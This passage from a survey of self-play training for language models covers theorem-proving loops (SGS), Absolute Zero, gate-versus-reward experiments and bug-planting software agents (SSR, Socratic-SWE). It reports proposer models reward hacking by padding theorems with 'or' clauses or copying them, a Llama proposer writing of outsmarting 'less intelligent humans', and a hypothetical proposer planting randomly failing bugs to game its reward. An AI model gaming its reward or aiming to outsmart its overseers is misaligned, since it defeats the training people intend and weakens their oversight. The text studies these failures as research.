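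The comparison with parallel sampling, in which the untrained 7B model keeps trying, is more informative. Yue and colleagues had found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. SGS beat parallel sampling, which suggests that training let it prove theorems the untrained model could not. However, the cumulative solve rate pools the successes of every version of the solver from the first round to the last, so it is not quite the same as a pass@k result.

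Bailey and colleagues also looked at the 1,346 targets that the best baseline had not proved after 4 million generations. SGS made steady progress on them from the start and had proved almost 10% after 8 million. This comparison favours SGS, since the baseline scores zero on these theorems by definition and had half as many generations. A second run of the baseline with a different random seed would probably have proved a few of them.

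A cumulative score can never fall, so it would also hide a collapse like the ones in Lin's experiments. But the solver's pass@8 on the targets, measured afresh in each round, rose steadily too, so the solver was not losing its earlier abilities. All these results come from theorems the solver was training on. Nobody gave it their proofs, so it found each new one itself, but the experiment did not test whether 200 rounds made it better at theorems outside the list.

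### How far to trust the predicted ceiling

To estimate where each method would end up with unlimited computing power, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the cumulative solve rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of generations so far, R₀ the starting solve rate and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of generations the curve takes to cover half the distance from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, the curve covers 90% of the distance at nine times C_mid and 99% only at 99 times C_mid. A run can therefore be far from its ceiling even when its gains have become very small.

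The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7% higher than the baseline's. Some of that ceiling is extrapolated. The baseline proved 1,977 targets, so even if SGS proved all of these and 10% of the rest, it would have proved about 2,110, or 63.5%, after 8 million generations.

Bailey and colleagues tested the fit by leaving out the last 30% of the data, which lowered the estimated ceiling by 1.6%. They also refit the curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the data. The estimated ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and the researchers advise caution about any smaller difference. They left out the first 100,000 generations because unusually fast gains there distorted the curve.

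Both tests reuse data from a single run, so they can't show how much a second run would differ. They also assume that the curve approaches a plateau smoothly, and a sudden change in the proposer's behaviour would make the forecast wrong. The 7% advantage over the baseline is large enough to be believable, especially as SGS stayed ahead in the observed data. The exact ceiling is much less certain, and it also depends on how many of the remaining targets are false because of translation errors.

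### How the loop fails without its safeguards

A run without the guide shows its purpose. In that run, the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate. After about 4 million generations, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could prove, but not easily, which earned it high rewards. But over 80% of these theorems had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

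An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding more parts is probably an easy way to make a theorem awkward to prove without making it false. The proposer was reward hacking even though Lean checked all the proofs correctly. The solver had more material to train on than in full SGS, yet it proved fewer targets throughout the run.

For example, one target was about the sides of a triangle. By round 195, the proposer with a guide was writing a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a step needed to prove the target by cases. The proposer without a guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives instead.

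Removing the guide lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 points, to 65.5%, and this version still easily beat the baseline. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and the targets, so that the proposer wrote theorems of suitable difficulty from any area of mathematics, the solver did no better than with no proposer. The difficulty of a practice theorem is a poor predictor of whether it will help with a particular target.

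A proposer that isn't trained can't learn to exploit its reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took this approach, using a fixed Gemini model to write problems. In the SGS experiments, a frozen proposer beat the baseline but did worse than even the trained proposer without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen proposer could write. Each round provided less useful practice, and the method gradually turned into ordinary training on a fixed list.

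The solver can also halt the loop. When Bailey and colleagues replaced its update rule with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its entropy collapsed quickly. The solver then proved most theorems either every time or never. Neither result earns the proposer any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The final solve rate was practically the same as for CISPO with no proposer. Bailey and colleagues think such methods could still work if a way to preserve variety were added.

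*CompassPlay* (2026) found another way for a proposer to fail, using the same targets, the same 7B model and an adapted version of SGS. Its proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. The reward was high if training on the new theorem's proof would move the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the original proof. The simplest way to earn a high reward was to repeat the original theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, and an earlier check found that most were the original with its names changed.

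Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the original kept near-copies below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. After 150 rounds, this version had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for a proposer rewarded only for difficulty. With one run of each, the gap of 21 could be chance. But the difficulty reward produced almost no copies in the same setting, which shows how specific these failures are to the reward.

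### When the set of proved theorems should keep growing

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask under what conditions such a loop could run forever. They model all theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems are linked if every prover of a given kind succeeds about as often on one as on the other. The proposer starts from a theorem with a known proof and follows a random link to a neighbouring one.

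Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- The loop starts with a collection of theorems whose proofs are known.
- Training works, in the sense that a prover trained on theorems with known proofs can then prove nearly all theorems of the same kind with a success rate of at least p.
- Success carries over to neighbours, so that the rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The proposer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
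- The graph is infinite and well connected, which means that any finite set of theorems has many links leading out of it.

The first four assumptions give one step of progress. If p is 0.5, the prover succeeds on a new neighbour at least 25% of the time, so 16 attempts give a 99% chance of finding a proof. The neighbour then joins the training data, and the prover can find proofs of its neighbours in the same way.

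The fifth assumption turns these steps into exponential growth. In its simplest form, it requires a constant κ such that, for every finite set of theorems,

κ × (number of links leaving the set) ≥ total number of links at each theorem in the set, added up

An infinite tree with four links at every point satisfies this with κ = 2. A long chain does not, because any stretch of it, even one of 1,000 theorems, has only two links leading out. The proved set can then grow by at most one theorem at each end per round.

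Chen and Li proved that, with high probability, the number of theorems the prover can handle after t rounds is at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

where ε is the share of training theorems that the prover fails to learn. With κ = 2 and ε = 5%, this minimum grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If ε exceeds 12.5%, the formula no longer guarantees any growth. The guarantee also has a price. Every round loses some of the theorems that the proposer is following, so in the worst case a run of 200 rounds with ε = 5% would need about 28,500 starting samples for each one that survives to the end.

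Real mathematics may violate the fifth assumption. Chen and Li consider graphs made of dense clusters with few links between them, and they suspect such clusters are related to the artificially complicated theorems that proposers tend to write. If a theorem has 999 links inside its cluster and three to other clusters, a proposer that picks links at random will take 334 rounds on average to leave the cluster, which is longer than the SGS run lasted. Meanwhile, the prover learns more and more variations on the same idea. Chen and Li designed a proposer that looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbouring theorems that lead to different parts of the graph. In an idealised graph with these numbers, it would leave the cluster on about three steps in four.

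Poor connections can't fully explain the failure in SGS, though. The runs with and without the guide started from the same model and targets, so the same mathematics was available to both. Only the run without the guide filled up with "or" statements, because of how the proposer was rewarded. Chen and Li's proposer has no reward to exploit. It follows a fixed random walk and does not adapt to the prover's progress, a limitation they acknowledge. Their theory also leaves out combining two known theorems into a third, which is a large part of how mathematicians work.

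### What people and other models supplied

No new human examples or corrections entered the training data during the 200 rounds. The people involved did most of their work beforehand, with help from several outside models:

- **The theorems.** They came from Goedel-Pset-V1, a public collection translated mainly from human-written problems, which range from school to undergraduate level.
- **The filtering.** Two other provers removed theorems that they found easy. One of them also tried to prove the opposite of each theorem, which exposed some false ones. From a random 5,000 of those left, GPT-5 mini removed another 1,677 that it judged impossible to prove.
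- **Format examples.** At first the guide followed the required answer format only 54.7% of the time. Training on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini raised this to over 99%.
- **Rules for the solver.** The solver often got stuck in endless loops when it used a tactic called "try", so any proof containing it earned nothing. Very long answers also received a penalty.
- **The guide's rubric.** Bailey and colleagues carried out a long test run, read the theorems that the proposer wrote, and changed the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

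The rubric is the most important of these for judging how independent the loop was. Its complexity scale gives a score of zero to conclusions that join several unrelated statements with "or". Nobody had to watch for this problem in the main run because people had seen it in an earlier run and written the remedy into the guide. A new kind of bad theorem that the rubric does not cover could still earn a high score. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the theorems that make good practice will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide too, by rewarding it for recognising practice theorems that soon lead to a proof of the target.

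## Absolute Zero: self-written programs, with and without the check

SGS needed thousands of theorems translated from human mathematics before its proposer could write anything useful. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started instead from one program, which returns its input unchanged, and a language model wrote all the later training tasks. A Python interpreter replaced the proof checker. It filtered out unusable programs and supplied the correct answers. Researchers later separated these two functions and found that, in Python, training collapsed without the filter even when the interpreter supplied the answers.

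### Three tasks from one program

Each task in Absolute Zero comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, a program might sort a list and return the two smallest numbers, so that [4, 1, 3] gives [1, 3]. The model practises three kinds of task:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. The checker runs the program on the model's answer, so [3, 9, 1] would also be correct here.
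- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The checker tests this program on further inputs that the model has not seen.

One model plays both proposer and solver. A round goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads six earlier programs and writes a different one, with an input. For induction, it receives an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
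2. The gate runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, give two different outputs or use forbidden modules, such as those for random numbers and dates.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each new task, which shows how hard the task is.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns the difficulty part of the SGS reward, 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, but nothing if all or none of the attempts succeeded.
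5. A single update trains the model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task.

Absolute Zero has no guide to score the quality of the tasks, and its proposer also took shortcuts. When Zhao and colleagues prompted it to build new programs out of earlier ones, it often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result, and they dropped the idea.

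### Gains on problems written by people

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied any training tasks. The table gives average accuracy before and after training.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% |
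| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0% → 55.2% | 27.5% → 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% |

The largest gains were in mathematics, although Absolute Zero trained the model only on programs. Averaged over mathematics and coding, the 7B coding model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. The model trained on human-curated problems still led in mathematics, with 41.6%. On Llama, training on human-written mathematics problems also produced better overall results than Absolute Zero. Larger coding models gained more. On tasks like those in training, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

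*CompassPlay* reran Absolute Zero on the 7B coding model with three random seeds and partly different benchmarks. Programming accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9%, and mathematics from 40.5% to 47.7%, so the main effect is reproducible. But in a single run that trained only the solver role, the model reached 55.0% in programming and 48.0% in mathematics. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty therefore added about two points in programming and nothing in mathematics. In the original experiments on the general 7B model, it had added 1.4 points overall.

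The *CompassPlay* method gave the proposer a more useful reward, but it needed 32 human-written mathematics problems as a guide to which tasks would help. It reached 58.4% in programming and 50.4% in mathematics. The model never trained on those problems, and the proposer never saw them.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found no sign that Absolute Zero training extended the range of problems a model could solve. They compared pass@k for the 3B and 7B coding models before and after training. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, and the untrained ones did better with many. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the training may have preserved the models' range better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Entropy fell during training, even though the proposer kept writing harder tasks.

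### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132, the Llama model was planning a deliberately convoluted function when it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", reported several worrying examples from the same model, and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

The context makes the sentence less alarming. The proposer was told to write a puzzle that could serve as an IQ test, and it earned the most reward when the solver almost always failed. Talk of outsmarting the reader fits that assignment, and one passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal. But the reward depended only on format and correct answers, so nothing in the loop would have discouraged this kind of reasoning if it had become common, and someone had to read the output to find it.

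### Separating the gate from the reward

In Absolute Zero, the interpreter both admits tasks and marks answers, so its results cannot show which job keeps training stable. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the two separately. They used GRPO to train a 4B Qwen model to predict program outputs, for up to 700 steps, and changed three things:

- The gate either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or admitted anything that software could parse.
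- The solver's reward was either grounded, meaning that its answer had to match the interpreter's, or self-judged. The self-judged reward was the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate. Software measured failure against either the real output (grounded) or the output that the proposer had claimed for its own program (self-judged).

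They ran seven of the eight combinations, in Python and in a small artificial language. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Self-judged | 67% | 63% |
| On | Self-judged | Self-judged | 67% | 60% |
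| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Self-judged | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Self-judged | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Self-judged | Self-judged | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate learned, and every run without it ended below 1%. In the most surprising run, which had a gate and two self-judged rewards, accuracy rose from 14% to 67% even though no reward depended on a correct answer. The gate checked only that a program ran and gave a repeatable output. A likely explanation is that the model's most common answer to such a program is usually right, so training for agreement also trains for accuracy. Because 14% is a low starting point, some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, as in Chaudhry's control run.

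### Two routes to collapse

With a self-judged solver, the model collapses by agreeing with itself on wrong answers. Suppose that the correct output is 14. Of the solver's 16 attempts, seven answer 12, five answer 14, and the other four all differ. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average of 0.30:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 7 | 0.44 | +0.89 |
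| 14 (correct) | 5 | 0.31 | +0.05 |
| Four other answers | 1 each | 0.06 | −1.62 |

The update strongly favours 12, so more attempts at similar programs agree on the wrong answer and the reward rises again. Once all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so nothing in the update corrects the error. Without the gate, the training pool also contains broken and ambiguous programs, from which the model can learn only to agree with itself.

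Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's real accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the gap approached its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, so the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Training tasks with no correct answer could produce such a gap by themselves, but accuracy on valid test problems also collapsed.

A grounded solver collapses differently, because some programs have ambiguous output. A Python program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order on each run. The interpreter records one order as correct, and a solver that predicts another valid order gets no reward. Floating-point numbers and side effects cause similar problems. As these programs fill the pool, the reward depends less on whether the solver understood the program and more on chance.

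This explains why learning stops, but not fully why accuracy falls from 14% to nearly zero. Pu and colleagues do not trace what the model learned as accuracy fell. Their proposer's reward may have worsened the fall, because it gives the maximum of 1 to a program that the solver never predicts correctly, whereas Absolute Zero's reward would give zero. The runs without a gate therefore differ from Absolute Zero in their reward as well as in lacking its filter.

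A grounded reward can also fail when it gives credit for near misses. *PhysEvolve* (2026) reports that over 100 rounds of self-play on physics problems, a model's predictions earned an average reward of 0.373, though none was exactly right. The model had learned to make safe guesses, such as a starting velocity of zero.

### Why a better proposer sped up the collapse

Without the gate, the self-judged solver collapsed sooner when its proposer's reward was grounded in real outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs. The solver's attempts agree more easily on these, and because it is rewarded only for agreement, it settles on a fixed answer sooner. Accurate feedback to the proposer doesn't correct the solver. With the gate on, a run with the same two rewards stayed stable and reached 67%.

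There is little evidence for this explanation. Both ungated runs ended near zero in Python, so the paradox is only about how fast they got there. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy (38% versus 18%).

### When a grounded reward was enough

Pu and colleagues built the artificial language to rule out explanations specific to Python. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid program returns a single whole number. For example, ADD(x, MAX(x, y)) returns 8 when x is 3 and y is 5. The output can't depend on the order of a set or how a decimal is displayed.

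In the artificial language, self-judged solvers still collapsed without the gate, so the drift towards agreement doesn't depend on Python's ambiguities. Grounded solvers did not collapse, finishing at 50% and 58%, close to the untrained model's 53%. The language's interpreter already guarantees what the gate checks, so the claim that no reward can keep training stable without a gate holds only where programs can have ambiguous outputs.

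A stable run has not necessarily improved, and the test was too small to show much about improvement. With 150 problems, each score has a margin of error of about eight points. The three gated runs reached 60% to 63%, so the best ungated run, at 58%, may have been just as good.

### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested how many bad programs a loop can tolerate. They used the Python version with both rewards self-judged and let the gate admit a fixed percentage of the programs it should have rejected. A leak of 5% means one bad program in 20 gets through, not that 5% of the training pool is bad.

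At a leak of 5%, the gap between agreement and real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy on output prediction fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, and was still 65.1% at a leak of 20%. At 40%, it was 0.4%. The collapse must begin somewhere between 20% and 40%, but Pu and colleagues tested no settings in that range.

The damage was harder to see on a broader test that mixed several kinds of problem. At a leak of 40%, the model scored 32.9%, slightly above its score before training, and it fell below that starting score only at 70%. A developer comparing the model before and after training would have seen no harm at 40%, even though the same training with a strict gate reached 61.9%. The training gap gave an earlier warning, but measuring it requires correct answers, which a fully self-judged loop doesn't have.

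Leaks can also do harm late in training. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, then fell to 42.0% at step 450, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. By step 500 it had recovered only to 48.1%. Oddly, the run that leaked 5% from the beginning did much better. Late leaks may be more harmful, or results may vary a lot between runs. Either way, hundreds of steps of normal scores did not show that the leak was safe.

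### Errors that a strict gate lets through

A program can pass every check and still do something other than what its description says. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this with a 4B model that was first taught to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote one-sentence descriptions with matching programs, and had to predict the output from the description and the input alone.

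The model had built its misreading into the programs, so the interpreter ran them correctly and returned wrong answers. In an audit of 1,302 such tasks, every answer agreed with the misreading. After three rounds, the model still gave the right answer on at most 3% of its attempts at the relevant test problems. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs used for marking, the share of right answers rose to between 23% and 58%.

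Absolute Zero avoids the problem in deduction and abduction, where the solver sees the program and the interpreter is right by definition. Running the program can correct real errors there. The untrained model in Chauhan's study rounded 54.5 to 55, whereas Python rounds it to the even number, 54. The model made this kind of mistake on about 61% of attempts, and training on the interpreter's outputs cut that to 4%. But a correct answer cannot help if the solver never produces it. The model initially followed another planted misreading on every attempt, and after six rounds it still did so on 96%.

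Corrections also had side effects. The model learned that Python's remainder for −7 divided by 3 is 2, not −1, but it began to make more mistakes when the division was exact, such as giving the remainder of −90 divided by 9 as 9 instead of 0. The share of such errors rose from 10% to between 29% and 38%, which testing only the original mistake would not have revealed. A control run not trained on the relevant programs showed some of the same effect, so the corrections were not the only cause.

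### The ceiling

Even with a strict gate and fully grounded rewards, accuracy in Pu and colleagues' experiment stalled after about step 440. It rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing plenty of new tasks, then more slowly as the solver practised on tasks already in the pool. In the strict run with self-judged rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool in the late stages, or about one of the 128 made at each step.

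Loosening the check did not help. The share of usable proposals stayed flat for leaks of up to 20% and rose only after training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the proposer had run short of new tasks at a suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

A single batch of outside tasks at the start may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues started Absolute Zero with programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, early programming scores were higher, but they levelled off at about the same point as without those programs, and mathematics scores were lower. A steady supply of outside tasks might work better, and real code repositories are one source.

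## Software agents that plant bugs and repair them

A model can learn what a program does by running it in a Python interpreter, but not how people build large software projects. Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), which researchers at Meta and two universities released in December 2025, moves the proposer and solver into real projects. A language model proposes a problem by damaging working code, then tries to repair it. The repair counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. The model became much better at fixing bugs that people had reported, but training grew unstable before the researchers could find out how much the method could improve it. In later experiments with smaller models, the gains from SSR and from a method built to improve on it levelled off within five rounds.

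### One bug from injection to repair

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The same set of weights is used to plant bugs and to repair them, and in both roles the model can run shell commands and edit files. It trains on code repositories, each packaged with the software it needs to run. The model gets no bug reports or instructions for running a project's tests.

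Suppose that one repository is a library for handling dates. The proposer explores the code, works out how to run the tests and chooses a set that pass. It might then delete the time-zone code from two files and tidy up the loose ends so that the rest of the library still runs. It submits five files, which together define the bug:

- a patch, or list of changes, that puts the bug into the code
- a script that runs the chosen tests
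- a list of the test files, so that software can restore the originals before marking a repair
- a parser, which turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a second patch, which deletes or weakens some of the tests that the bug breaks.

The second patch imitates a bug that has slipped past a project's tests, and the tests it removes later become the solver's instructions.

The gate then checks that enough tests pass on the original code. The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of tests fail, and the second patch must hide some of those failures. Another check restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the gate treats that file as padding and rejects the bug. It would therefore also reject a bug in which no failing test passes until the solver has repaired two files together.

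The solver receives the damaged library with the weakened tests, but not the project's version history, from which it could copy the original code. Its instructions contain the removed tests and a request to make them pass. After it submits a repair, software restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

The solver has access to the tests that determine its reward, so it could write code that satisfies those tests and nothing else. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future. Reward hacking did occur in Composer, a commercial coding agent discussed later.

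Failed repairs can become new tasks. If the solver restores time zones but mishandles daylight saving, software can save the half-repaired library as a new bug for the solver to fix. These "higher-order" bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while writing code more closely than bugs made by deleting code do. SSR reuses a failed repair only once, because further reuse would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

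### The proposer's reward

The solver makes eight attempts at each bug, and s is the share that succeed. The proposer's reward, adapted from Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty, is

- −1 if the bug fails the gate's checks
- −α if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s if s lies strictly between 0 and 1.

With α set to 0.8, the last line becomes 1 − 1.8s.

| Attempts that succeed | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|
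| 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | −0.575 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The solver learns little from bugs it always fixes (s = 1) or never fixes (s = 0), but the proposer's penalty for them is slightly smaller than for an invalid bug, so the proposer still has a reason to produce valid ones. The formula already approaches this penalty as s nears 1. At s = 0, the penalty creates a sharp drop in reward, which discourages the proposer from making bugs that are nearly impossible to fix.

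If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the average reward works out as

1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)⁸]

When the solver has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt (p = 0.05), about two-thirds of bugs go unsolved and the proposer's average reward is −0.28. The average reward peaks at 0.37 when p = 0.26, though Wei and colleagues describe the best rate as around 0.2. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, and the average reward is still 0.25 at p = 0.4.

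The solver did almost as well when the researchers replaced this design with a reward of 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. They suspect that a single noisy number carries too little information about what made a bug hard. *CompassPlay* also found that rewarding difficulty added little to Absolute Zero.

### What self-play added

The main run lasted 150 training steps on 512 GPUs. The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had checked, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. SSR had trained only on tasks defined by tests, but its skills carried over to these benchmarks, which describe problems in ordinary language.

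Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same repositories using human-written or human-curated issue descriptions, together with their tests and test commands. SSR stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified was about two points, so the 10.4-point gain is much larger than noise would explain, but a small lead over the baseline at any one step could be noise. The comparison suggests that planted bugs can replace human-written task descriptions, at least for a run of this length. SSR still relied on human-written tests, because every test file used to define a bug had to exist in the repository already, which means people had written most of the checker.

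People also had to tell the proposer how to make useful bugs. When simply asked to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Instructions to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. Mixing these with instructions to undo past changes from the project's history, which can bring back bugs that programmers had fixed, worked best. Both sets of instructions are detailed, with 11 or 12 steps.

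Training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at fixing them. Training it only to repair, on a fixed collection of solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, also did worse than full self-play. The researchers conclude that the supply of bugs must keep changing as the model does. But the repair-only model also got no practice at planting bugs, which includes finding the right tests and working out which code they depend on. The experiment does not show whether the fixed supply of bugs or the missing practice mattered more.

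Attempts to scale SSR further failed because the model began to produce gibberish, even though the researchers had followed published advice on stable training. They list possible causes, including poor settings, the length of the tasks and self-play itself.

### The case for outside material

Wei and colleagues argue that a loop with no outside material cannot acquire knowledge that is missing from both the model and the rules of its environment. In their example, a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python, but not the far larger body of knowledge in real codebases, because most of it does not follow from the rules of the language. Running small programs would not reveal how a particular web framework handles logins, for instance.

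AlphaZero needed no outside material because the rules of chess determine which moves are good. A closed loop can also improve a lot without contradicting the argument, because a model can get better at using what it already knows. Absolute Zero may be an example, since it made large gains in mathematics after training only on programs. The argument implies a limit on what a loop can discover, but it gives no way to predict when a particular loop will stall.

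SSR's repositories supply code that people wrote for real purposes, tests that describe what the code should do, and a history of earlier mistakes. Variety also seems to matter. Training on just 23 repositories from the benchmarks' own projects, in versions that predated the test problems, did no better than training on a larger number of unrelated repositories.

The proposer still has an incentive to game the loop when it works on real code. In theory, a clever enough proposer could plant code that fails at random three times in four, then hide it from the solver by scrambling the rest of the project. The solver could never improve its odds, and the proposer would keep earning close to its maximum reward. A simpler proposer could get stuck on one kind of problem and keep making it longer, for example by asking for the product of ever larger numbers.

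Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions instead of letting self-play run its full course, as it can in chess. They also advise against using such a loop to improve a model's natural language without continued human examples. When they tried having the model write its own issue descriptions, it copied the tests, contradicted itself and converged on the same patterns.

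### Bugs that nobody would write

A planted bug can pass every check and still be poor training for repairing bugs made by people. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on single Python functions, letting a 7B model change correct code in any way. As training went on, the model's bugs became harder and it got better at repairing them, but its repair rate on bugs made by people rose early and later declined. The tests could confirm that a change had broken the code, but not that a programmer might plausibly have made it.

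Their remedy was a pool of 900 reference bugs, some written or edited by people and others taken from code that language models had got wrong. The proposer earned extra reward for bugs that resembled these, and the solver sometimes trained on the reference bugs. Averaged over four sources of bugs, the untrained model repaired 25.8%, ordinary self-play 29.1% and the version anchored to the reference bugs 36.1%. With ten attempts per bug, the anchored version still led ordinary self-play, 57.2% to 48.3%, so greater consistency alone does not explain its advantage. Another comparison in the same paper gives ordinary self-play only 20.9%, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

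The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes tasks that are valid, tasks the model can learn from, and tasks that exercise the skills it will need later. SSR's gate checks that tasks are valid, and its reward is designed to favor tasks the model can learn from. Whether the tasks exercise the skills it will need later depends on the repositories and on the instructions that people wrote for the proposer.

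### Socratic-SWE: targeting past mistakes

Socratic-SWE, from Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses the model's own trajectories to decide what it should practise. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a 9B model as both proposer and solver. Each round has four stages:

1. A separate 27B model reads the solver's successes and failures and condenses them into "skills", which are structured notes on recurring mistakes and useful repair methods.
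2. The proposer takes a repository and a skill, and plants a bug that exercises the skill.
3. A gate checks that the bug is well formed, refers to real code, gives stable test results and has at least one valid repair.
4. The solver practises on the accepted bugs and produces new trajectories.

One set of notes is about OAuthLib, a library for login and authorisation. The solver had confused settings of the same type, such as two similar web addresses, so the bugs suggested in the notes swap those addresses or store a value under the wrong name.

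The proposer's reward also differs from SSR's. For a valid bug it is

reward = cos(g, G)

where g is the direction in which practising on the bug would move the model's weights, and G is the direction that would improve its performance on 100 trusted tasks. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. The model never trains on the trusted tasks, but they influence which bugs the proposer learns to make.

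Xiao and colleagues ran their own version of SSR on the same 9B model, with 12,000 accepted tasks per round for both methods. They planned three rounds and later extended both runs to five. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Round | SSR | Socratic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 44.2% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 47.8% | 51.6% |
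| 5 | 48.0% | 52.0% |

They conclude that SSR plateaus two rounds earlier than Socratic-SWE. The two differ more clearly in their scores than in when they plateau, since by round 5 SSR was gaining 0.2 points and Socratic-SWE 0.4, or one and two problems out of 500. Socratic-SWE passed SSR's final score in round 2. It also led on all three other benchmarks after round 3, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. A version of Absolute Zero adapted to repositories did worse than both, peaking at 45.0% in round 2 and falling to 44.4% in round 3.

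Xiao and colleagues blame the plateau on the fixed set of repositories. As the skills cover more of the mistakes those projects can expose, new bugs increasingly yield lessons the skills already include. The researchers did not test whether adding repositories would restart progress.

Socratic-SWE takes three things from outside the loop: its repositories, the 27B model that writes the skills, and the 100 trusted tasks. The 27B model made little difference, since the score after three rounds fell only from 50.4% to 49.8% when the 9B model wrote its own skills. Removing the skills lowered the score to 46.2%. Replacing the trusted-task reward with one for difficulty alone gave 47.4%, close to SSR's 47.0%, so a small sample of relevant problems guided training better than difficulty did. The trusted tasks cover several programming languages and came from an existing benchmark, so people had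 already decided what kind of software work mattered.

### SWE-Growth: adding a teacher

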